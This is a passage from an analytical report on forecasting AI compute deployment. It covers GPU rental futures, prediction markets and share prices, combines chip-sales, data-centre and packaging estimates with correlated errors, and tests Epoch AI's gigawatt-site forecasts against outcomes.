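The futures did not open on 5 October as planned. On 19 August the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) had asked the public how it should treat such contracts, with replies due by 20 October (Baker Botts, *CFTC Seeks Comment on Listing of Compute Derivatives*, 2026). Campbell reported in *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* that approval would not come in time. *CME on Track for Record Year* (Basar, 2026), published on 23 October, quotes CME's chief executive, Terrence Duffy, as still hoping for approval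 "sooner rather than later". In mid-November CME's website still described the launch as pending.

Without trading, there was no volume or futures curve to analyze. Silicon Data publishes its own forward curves for the H100, B200 and A100, up to 36 months ahead, but these are the company's estimates, and nobody has to risk money on them.

A real curve would be unusually informative, because computing capacity can't be stored. A trader can buy gold today and keep it for a year, so the one-year futures price of gold stays close to today's price plus interest and storage. It contains little news about next year. An unused GPU-hour is lost, which breaks this link and leaves:

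futures price = expected rental rate + risk premium

The risk premium can be negative. If many neoclouds want protection and few buyers offer it, a contract might trade at $2.30 even though everyone expects a rate of $2.50. Someone who read the curve as a pure forecast would then overestimate how likely traders think rents are to fall.

Rental contracts of different lengths can provide a rough substitute. If a one-year contract costs $2.35 an hour and a two-year contract costs $2.15, the implied rate for the second year is 2 × 2.15 − 2.35, or $1.95 an hour. The two-year figure is invented, but SemiAnalysis collects real ones for terms of up to five years and sells them to subscribers. Long contracts may include a discount for commitment, so the $1.95 may understate the rate people expected.

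### Rival contracts and prediction markets

Several other exchanges want to offer similar contracts. According to Trading Technologies, Intercontinental Exchange (ICE), which owns the New York Stock Exchange, has announced one contract based on Ornn's spot index and another based on NativX's energy-adjusted index. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) notes that Nodal Exchange announced a plan with Compute Desk on 3 September.

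Markets Media reports in *Compute becomes currency of the AI age* (2026) that the start-up Architect has applied to open a US exchange for compute futures and options. Trading Technologies says Architect's contracts are linked to Ornn's index, while Transformer says they are linked to Compute Desk's. The two may be describing different products. Architect and Nodal were both still seeking approval on 18 November, according to Srinivasan's *Compute Desk raises $45m to build clearing infrastructure for compute futures* (2026).

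If all these contracts start trading, they will settle against at least four indexes, so two H100 futures prices could differ because their indexes are built differently, even if traders had identical expectations.

Duffy questioned why CME faced a long review when the prediction market Kalshi already offered a similar product (Bautzer, 2026, *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*). Kalshi lists yes-or-no contracts on whether the rental price will be above a given level. If "above $2.50" costs 70 cents and "above $3.00" costs 30 cents, and each pays $1 if correct, traders put the chances at about 70% and 30%. The rental price is then about equally likely to be above or below $2.75.

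Polymarket, which runs on a blockchain, lets traders bet on the range in which a price will end the year. In mid-August, with Ornn's B200 index at $6.17, traders saw a 65% chance of a year-end price below $6.00 but only a 5% chance of one below $3.50, so they expected a small fall. Both markets use Ornn's index, so agreement between them would not confirm that the index was right.

Thin trading is a bigger weakness. For some weeks Armani could not calculate a Kalshi rate because too few of the contracts had traded. The bets most closely related to the quantity of hardware, on the revenue and margins of Nvidia's data-centre business and on Broadcom's AI revenue, had attracted only $124,000 across the two platforms, compared with $230 million for bets on company valuations. Kalshi's markets for memory prices had traded just $13,000 in their first few weeks.

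Far more money goes into perpetual futures on Hyperliquid, a blockchain-based exchange. These contracts never expire. Regular payments between buyers and sellers, known as funding, keep their price close to that of the underlying share. In the week to 16 August, trading in contracts on memory and storage companies totalled $7.16 billion, compared with $219 million for Nvidia.

Funding rates can reverse within days as traders change their minds. On 13 July, buyers of SK Hynix contracts were paying sellers at an annual rate of 297%. Two days later, sellers were paying buyers at 63%. The reversal reflected how much traders had borrowed and which way they were betting, not a change in the supply of memory or accelerators.

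### What share and memory prices add

Share prices respond within seconds, and they can reflect orders and delays long before a company reports them. But a share is a claim on many years of profit. One simple formula for its value assumes that the yearly payment to shareholders grows at a steady rate:

share price = next year's payment ÷ (required return − growth rate)

With a payment of $5, a required return of 9% and growth of 4%, the share is worth $100. If investors cut their growth forecast to 3%, perhaps because they expect fewer data centres, it falls to $83. It also falls to $83 if they keep the 4% forecast but demand a return of 10%, for instance because interest rates have risen. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) makes the same point about AI companies, whose valuations depend on both cash-flow scenarios and discount rates.

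Three episodes suggest that investors' mood can easily mislead anyone forecasting deployment. In January 2025, an efficient model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek raised doubts about how many chips AI would need, which caused a sell-off. Yet sales of AI computing capacity grew rapidly that year.

In March 2026 the shares of CoreWeave and two other neoclouds, Nebius and IREN, were near the bottom of their recent range while rents were soaring. SemiAnalysis saw this as a disconnect between the market and reality. But investors may have been worried that supply would eventually catch up, and the unsold servers of late November suggest that this worry had some basis.

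The third episode was the crash of July 2026, when South Korea's main share index fell by a record 33%, led by SK Hynix and Samsung. Part of the selling came from a heavily indebted AI fund that was forced to sell most of its shares. Nvidia's revenue nevertheless grew 20% from the July quarter to the October quarter, and the value of South Korea's chip exports was still rising in November.

Memory prices are closer to the physical supply chain. J.P. Morgan, which calls memory the latest bottleneck for AI, expects DRAM to cost more than five times as much at the end of 2026 as it did in early 2024. Goldman Sachs treats memory and GPU rental prices as leading indicators of a downturn in AI investment. This seems reasonable, since a sudden glut would probably lower both before companies reported smaller orders.

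Higher memory prices, though, can accompany either faster or slower deployment. Chip designers may be buying more memory, or servers may have become so expensive that operators postpone purchases. Both happened in early 2026. Determining which effect is larger requires data on quantities, such as high-bandwidth memory shipped or accelerators sold.

### Prices compared with physical records

Prices are usually faster than physical records but much harder to convert into a number of working chips:

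| | Rental rates | Share prices | Permits, customs and power records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Daily to monthly | Seconds | One day to several months |
| Coverage | Mostly neoclouds | Listed companies | Often one country or set of sites |
| A rise may mean | More demand or late supply | Higher profits, lower interest rates or optimism | More buildings, equipment or planned power |
| Main way to distort it | Posted rates and hidden discounts | Promotion and borrowed money | False declarations and speculative requests |

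Rental rates have a serious coverage problem. The largest AI developers build their own data centres or sign private contracts for tens of thousands of chips, and Transformer notes that the neocloud indexes do not include these deals. A public rate could rise because small customers were competing for the few GPUs left over, while most new hardware went to buyers whose prices were not public.

Providers can also influence the indexes. David Wender, a former trader now at the start-up Symmetric Research, says that a provider could report a high GPU price and quietly discount something else. If a customer pays $2.50 for a GPU and $0.50 for storage, the provider could charge $2.90 and $0.10 instead, raising the reported GPU price by 16% without changing the customer's total bill. A higher reported price would help the provider borrow against its chips.

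The CFTC raises similar concerns about providers changing their posted rates or moving capacity between marketplaces while an index is being measured. It also asks whether listing futures would change what providers publish. An index that is accurate today could become less accurate once large bets depend on it.

### Can outside data beat the market?

Share prices may not reflect everything in public records, so an investor might gain by counting cooling towers. The best-known evidence comes from retail. In *On the Capital Market Consequences of Big Data*, Zsolt Katona, Marcus Painter and colleagues used satellite images to count cars outside the shops of 44 American retailers. Buying shares in companies with unusually full car parks, and betting against those with empty ones, earned about 4–5% in the three days around their quarterly results. Prices had not reflected the counts beforehand,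 even though some hedge funds were paying for them.

The usual reply is that such profits shrink as more people use the data. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016), McLean and Pontiff examined 97 published ways of predicting share returns. Returns from trading on them were 58% lower after publication than in the original studies. Returns were already 26% lower between the end of each study's sample and its publication, so some of the drop reflects flukes in the original data. The rest is consistent with investors copying the strategies.

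Higher returns at companies with many new data centres would not prove that investors had overlooked the permits either. Investors might instead have demanded extra reward for the risk of owning heavily indebted builders. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* cites the economist Eugene Fama's argument that every test of market efficiency also tests a theory of what returns investors should expect.

*The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which more computing power lets traders extract better forecasts from public records but makes the price itself a less precise signal. If real markets behave this way, an analyst would have more reason to read the records directly, even when thousands of traders are doing the same.

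A similar test would be difficult for AI hardware. The car-park researchers could compare dozens of retailers, but only a few companies sell accelerators in volume. By late 2026, the boom had produced only about 15 quarterly results from each. Sales also grew in most of those quarters, so a strategy of buying whenever new construction appeared would have seemed to work whether or not the images contained new information.

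Forecasting deployment does not require beating the market, however. Microsoft's share price may fully reflect a new data centre in Wisconsin, but no one can work out the building's 369 megawatts from that price. A permit or satellite image can therefore be the best evidence of how many chips the site will hold, even if it is of no use to a trader.

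## Combining the records and testing the forecast

To estimate how much hardware will start running next quarter, an analyst has to combine records that differ in timing, units and reliability. The table below compares these records, assuming, as Epoch AI does, that chips start running one quarter after sale. A negative net lead means the hardware is typically running before the record appears.

| Record | Published | Net lead | Coverage | Main error | Ease of inflating |
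|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC's sales | Monthly | About 19 weeks | Most accelerators designed outside China | Phone chips, wafer prices | Hard |
| Server makers' sales | Monthly | −1 to 10 weeks | Racks built by Taiwanese companies | Other products, who buys the chips | Hard |
| Nvidia's accounts | Quarterly | −3 to 10 weeks | About 65% of computing capacity | Price per chip | Hard, though credit can bring orders forward |
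| South Korean chip exports | Three times a month | About 20 weeks | Two of the three main memory makers | Memory prices, other uses | Hard |
| US import data | Monthly | Little or none | Hardware entering one country | Ordinary computers, double counting | Moderate |
| Building and air permits | Irregularly | 13 months before to 9 months after | One site at a time | Changed plans, spare generators | Moderate |
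| Satellite images | Every few days to months | 16–35 months from land clearing, 5–8 from a finished roof | About 46% of capacity, in Epoch AI's database | Type of chip, date of first use | Hard |
| Requests for grid power | Roughly monthly in Texas | Often two years or more | Large sites that use the grid | Duplicate and speculative requests | Easy |
| Texas stability studies | Quarterly | 4–7 months before connection | Large sites in one state | Sites that aren't for AI, slow growth in power use | Moderate |
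| Blockchain GPU networks | Within minutes | None | Under 2% of accelerators, even on their own claims | Fake or idle machines | Easy |
| Rental rates | Daily to monthly | Uncertain | Mostly neoclouds | Strong demand looks like late supply | Moderate |
| Share prices | Within seconds | Uncertain | Listed companies | Interest rates, investors' mood | Moderate |

Records of early plans tend to be the easiest to inflate, because a request or an announcement costs little. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) forecasts that developers will achieve only 25% of the power they planned for giant data centres between 2021 and 2025. Those plans would use 33.5% of North America's electricity if achieved in full, and 8.4% if only a quarter were achieved. Land clearing is harder to fake, because it costs money and anyone can check it in aerial or satellite images.

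### From several records to one estimate

An analyst first converts every record to one unit, such as H100e, then shifts each record by its own lag. For chips that started work in the first quarter of 2026, the analyst uses sales from October to December 2025 and packaging from about eight weeks earlier, early August to early November.

Epoch AI's estimates of chip sales imply that customers bought about 4 million H100e in each of the last two quarters of 2025, so assuming a delay of two quarters instead of one would barely change the estimate for early 2026. The choice of delay would matter more in most quarters, because sales usually grow.

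Data-centre records provide another estimate. Globaia (2026) republished Epoch AI's data-centre database as it stood on 4 September. In that copy, the capacity of the listed sites grew by 2.1 million H100e between 1 January and 1 April. If the database covers 46% of the world's capacity, the total increase was about 4.7 million H100e. Epoch AI's interval for coverage is 30% to 79%, which puts the increase between 2.7 and 7.1 million.

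Suppose a third estimate, from packaging output, gives 3.4 million. This figure is invented, and the standard errors in the example are rough judgements. A standard error is the typical size of an estimate's error, and its square is the variance.

The usual way to combine such estimates is to weight each by the inverse of its variance:

combined estimate = sum of (estimate ÷ variance) ÷ sum of (1 ÷ variance)

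standard error = √(1 ÷ sum of (1 ÷ variance))

| Source | New capacity (million H100e) | Standard error | 1 ÷ variance | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales one quarter earlier | 4.0 | 0.8 | 1.56 | 59% |
| Data centres, scaled up for coverage | 4.7 | 1.6 | 0.39 | 15% |
| Packaging output | 3.4 | 1.2 | 0.69 | 26% |

The combined estimate is 3.9 million H100e, with a standard error of 0.61 million and a 90% interval of 2.9 to 5.0 million. The data-centre figure has little influence because its standard error is twice that of the sales figure, so it gets a quarter of the sales figure's weight. Many errors in this field are multiplicative, such as a price that is 20% too high, so averaging the logarithms of the estimates would be more careful.

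When another figure arrives, the analyst can update the result without starting again:

new estimate = old estimate + (old variance ÷ (old variance + variance of the new figure)) × (new figure − old estimate)

If customs data later indicated 5.0 million, with a standard error of 1.5 million, the estimate would rise to 4.1 million and its standard error would fall to 0.57 million. But if Epoch AI raised its sales estimate from 4.0 to 4.4 million, the new figure should replace the old one rather than be combined with it, because it corrects the same evidence.

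### Why agreement can mislead

These formulas assume that the sources' errors are unrelated. Epoch AI's sales and data-centre estimates don't meet that condition, because Epoch AI often infers a site's chips from its own sales and ownership data. An error in the sales model can therefore affect both estimates.

Scaling up for coverage links the two estimates more strongly, because Epoch AI calculates the 46% coverage figure by comparing its data centres with its own chip-sales database. If its sales total were 20% too high, the data centres would seem to cover a smaller share of the world total than they really do. Scaling up by that share would then make the data-centre estimate 20% too high as well, so the two estimates could agree perfectly and both be wrong.

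The packaging estimate also shares errors with the others. Converting packages to H100e requires a guess about the mix of chips, and converting them to deployments requires the same assumed delay that the sales estimate uses.

The variance of a weighted average has to include these links:

variance = sum of (weight² × variance) + 2 × sum over each pair of (weight × weight × correlation × standard error × standard error)

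If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the original weights give a variance of 0.38 + 0.33, or 0.71. The standard error is the square root of 0.71, or 0.84 million.

| Method | Estimate (million H100e) | True standard error if correlations are 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Three sources, weighted as if independent | 3.9 | 0.84 |
| Three sources, with the best weights | 3.9 | 0.78 |
| Chip sales alone | 4.0 | 0.80 |

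The central estimate hardly changes, but an analyst who assumed independence would have reported a standard error of 0.61 million. Averaging all three estimates with the original weights is slightly worse than using chip sales alone. The best weights are 88% for sales, 16% for packaging and −4% for data centres, so leaving out the data-centre figure would be sensible in practice.

The correlation of 0.5 is also a guess. Measuring it would require a long record of each source's past errors, and the boom has lasted only a few years. A forecast could show this uncertainty by giving results for several correlations.

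Evidence that doesn't depend on the shared assumptions also helps. Comparing power rather than chips avoids having to guess which chips a site contains. Company disclosures can be another check. In October 2025, the head of Amazon's cloud business said that about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* describes this as consistent with the seven buildings it had marked as operational.

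Totals from property companies are more independent, but they often measure something else. Where's Your Ed At cites the property firm CBRE's figure of 2,497 megawatts taken up in the main US data-centre markets in 2025, and other reports of 700 megawatts to 2 gigawatts a quarter, or 2.8–8 gigawatts a year. CBRE's figure may leave out remote campuses such as Abilene, so neither number could simply go into the average.

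### Rules for a fair test

A forecast should use only what the public knew on the day it was made. This is hard to ensure because databases revise both their past entries and their predictions. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Changelog* recorded that the expected opening of the last two Abilene buildings had moved from July to November. Someone who later compared the database's expected date with its opening date would find no error. Testing the original forecast requires a copy of the database saved before the change.

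Entries for the past can change even more. A June 2026 version of Epoch AI's data listed 760,000 H100e at Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio on 28 May, which made it the world's largest AI data centre at the time. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus*, updated in October, puts the site at 419,000 H100e until the end of August. A forecast that matched the June figure would have looked far too high by October.

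Testing a forecast also requires checking whether the outcome was observed. Epoch AI's automatic log recorded "buildout progress" at Abilene on 1 November, when estimated IT power rose from 618 to 824 megawatts. But the site's entry describes that date as an estimate, based on how long an earlier building took. If a projected date becomes the recorded date once it passes, checking the forecast against the record only compares the forecast with itself.

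The event being forecast also needs an exact definition. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) called the New Carlisle campus "fully operational" in October 2025, although it reported only seven of 30 planned buildings running. A forecast of the site's opening date could be right or wrong depending on whether "open" means the first building, the seventh or the last.

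False alarms deserve as much attention as successes. In January 2026, Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached 1 gigawatt, but 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that a satellite image published by Epoch AI showed only about 350 megawatts of cooling. Anyone who relied on Musk's announcement would have recorded the milestone about five months too early.

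A list of successes chosen by the forecaster doesn't show how often its forecasts were wrong. In disputing claims that half of the US data centres due in 2026 were late, SemiAnalysis says it spotted several real delays early. It also says it "successfully predicted" that CoreWeave would have 1.7 gigawatts of active power by the end of 2026. This figure matched CoreWeave's own guidance, so SemiAnalysis predicted the guidance well, but its forecast of the power itself can't be checked until the year is over.

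A forecast built from permits and images should beat simpler methods that take almost no effort, such as extending recent growth, repeating the company's guidance, or using market prices where a suitable contract exists.

### Did five sites reach a gigawatt on time?

On 4 November 2025, Epoch AI forecast that five US data centres would "likely cross" 1 gigawatt of total power in 2026. It named a month for each, which makes the forecast unusually easy to test. Most later entries give IT power, so for these the table gives IT power multiplied by a PUE of 1.2 for New Carlisle, 1.4 for Colossus 2, about 1.43 for Abilene, and a range of 1.2 to 1.4 for Fayetteville and Prometheus.

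| Site | Forecast for 2026 | When it reached 1 GW | Total power then, or latest | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | January | About 23 March | 1.09 GW | 2 months late |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | February | By 15 June | 1.32 GW | 4 months late |
| Fayetteville, Georgia | March | Never, on current plans | 0.76–0.89 GW | Missed |
| Prometheus, Ohio | May | Not by early December | 0.81–0.95 GW | More than 6 months late |
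| Abilene, Texas | July | About 1 November | 1.18 GW | Nearly 4 months late |

All five sites were forecast to pass the mark by the end of July, but only two had. A third has passed it since. Measured from the middle of each forecast month, these three sites were late by 67, 120 and 109 days, an average of 99 days. That average leaves out the two worst misses, the sites that have not yet passed the mark. The median across all five is 120 days, and it will not change however late those two are.

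An error of four months, though small for a construction project, is large for a forecast of computing capacity. If capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, a forecast that runs four months early overstates capacity on any given date by about half. The shortfall at these five sites was probably smaller, partly because Colossus 2 went well past 1 gigawatt. The sites had about 4.2 gigawatts at the end of July, compared with the 5 gigawatts or more that the forecast implied.

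Most of the outcomes are also Epoch AI's estimates, so the size of each error is approximate. The March date for New Carlisle is based on how long earlier buildings took, but some generators for the next five buildings still looked incomplete in an image from 9 February, which makes January very unlikely. At Abilene, the 618 megawatts that Oracle reported on 10 September correspond to only about 880 megawatts of total power, so the site had missed July whatever the exact date.

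Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* relies on a SpaceX filing and estimates of cooling and turbine power. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* puts the site's generating capacity at about 1.3 gigawatts, which would be enough for the total in the table. The site probably crossed 1 gigawatt between 6 April, when it had 490 megawatts of IT power, and 15 June, when it had 946.

The forecasts missed for different reasons. Epoch AI's February date for Colossus 2 was 12 months after land clearing began, which matched xAI's own construction schedule, but the work took up to 15.5 months. Epoch AI had already called Fayetteville "borderline". Its entry for that site, *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*, now lists 636 megawatts of IT power as both the current and the final figure, so the site would need a PUE of almost 1.6 to reach 1 gigawatt.

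Epoch AI probably counted too many buildings at Prometheus. In April it removed five data centres and a tent-like structure from its estimate after an industry expert said they did not contain the AI chips Epoch had assumed. Power was another problem. On 31 August, infrared video from a drone showed warm roof vents on four of six tents at the southern end of the site and cold vents on the other two. About 69% of the gas plant beside them was running. Further north, 12 more tents looked complete but had no main power supply.

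Prometheus may reach 1 gigawatt in January 2027 if its PUE is 1.4, but not until July 2027 if it is 1.2. Meta's own guidance was no more precise. In ITPro's *Meta working on a 5GW data center to supercharge AI infrastructure*, the company describes a 1-gigawatt cluster due to "come online in 2026". Part of the cluster was already running in 2025, so whether the statement is true depends on how much of the site must be running to count as online.

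Correcting the forecast for typical delays would have helped in some cases. Before Epoch AI made its forecast, ERCOT had reported that large loads in Texas started about 220 days late on average. Adding 220 days to Epoch AI's dates would have made them too late by 153 days at New Carlisle, 100 at Colossus 2 and 111 at Abilene. The average error at these three sites would have risen from 99 days to 121, but the date for Prometheus would have moved to late December, much closer to current projections.

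Percentages would have made the forecast easier to judge. The Brier score is the average of (probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. If "likely" meant 80% for each site, the forecast scores 0.40 at the end of July and, if neither remaining site crosses by 31 December, 0.28 for all of 2026. A 50% forecast for every site would have scored 0.25.

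Five sites are too few for a firm conclusion, especially since they competed for the same turbines, transformers and electricians. Still, all five forecasts were too early, which is a good reason to add a few months to similar ones.

### Other forecasts with known results

Epoch AI's other predictions from November 2025 were more accurate, and Nvidia's revenue forecasts are a useful comparison. The table also includes projections saved in June and September 2026.

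| What was forecast | Made in | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity of Colossus 2, the largest site in 2026 | November 2025 | 1.4 million H100e | 1.475 million by early December |
| First phase of Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin | November 2025 | March 2026 | April 2026 |
| Nvidia's revenue, quarter to January 2026 | November 2025 | $65 billion | $68.1 billion |
| Nvidia's revenue, quarter to October 2026 | August 2026 | $108 billion | $115.8 billion |
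| 1.1 million H100e at Colossus 2 | June 2026 | 1 July | 15 June |
| 820,000 H100e at New Carlisle | June 2026 | 21 June | About 19 October |
| 840,000 H100e at Prometheus | June 2026 | 26 August | 770,000 in early December |
| IT power at all sites in Epoch AI's database | September 2026 | 17.9 GW on 1 December | 15.7 GW in early December |

Nvidia's forecasts were too low, while most construction dates were too early and would have led an analyst to overestimate how much hardware was deployed by a given date. Combining the two could have reduced the error.

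The forecast for two buildings at New Carlisle followed a reasonable rule but was too early. Epoch AI normally assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete, unless power or cooling is still missing. The two roofs were probably finished in late January, which put the start at about 21 June. An image from 3 June showed that generators and cooling equipment were still under construction, so Epoch AI later delayed the estimated start by four months, to October.

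The September projection of 17.9 gigawatts may be higher than Epoch AI expected, because Globaia seems to spread each site's growth evenly between the dates in the database, which would count part of a building before it opens. Even so, the database's total grew by only 2.4 gigawatts from Globaia's September figure, about half of the projected 4.6, and some of that growth came from newly added sites. A fairer test would compare only the sites in both versions of the database.

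The latest version of the database also allows the forecast to be compared with trend growth. The record for the largest AI data centre rose from 80,000 H100e in August 2024 to 370,000 in October 2025. Extending that growth gives 1.63 million H100e for early December 2026, about 10% too high. Epoch AI's forecast of 1.4 million was 5% too low. The comparison slightly favours the trend, because the earlier records come from the June 2026 version rather than one saved in November 2025.

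The trend did better in June 2026. Epoch AI found that the record was doubling every seven months, which implies about 1.45 million H100e by early December, within 2% of the result. The same version of the database listed no planned site larger than 1.1 million H100e until October 2027. A slightly earlier copy still put Colossus 2 at only 1.11 million, so the expansion appeared in public records very late.

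Each method therefore performed best once. The trend can allow for projects that nobody has found yet, but it can't show where they will be or who will own them. Market prices provided no serious alternative forecast, because no actively traded contract pays out on a data centre's opening or the number of chips in it.

In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast that the whole Fairwater site in Wisconsin would be operational by September 2027. That forecast is still open, but Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* now gives the second quarter of 2028. If the new date is right, the original was at least six months too early.
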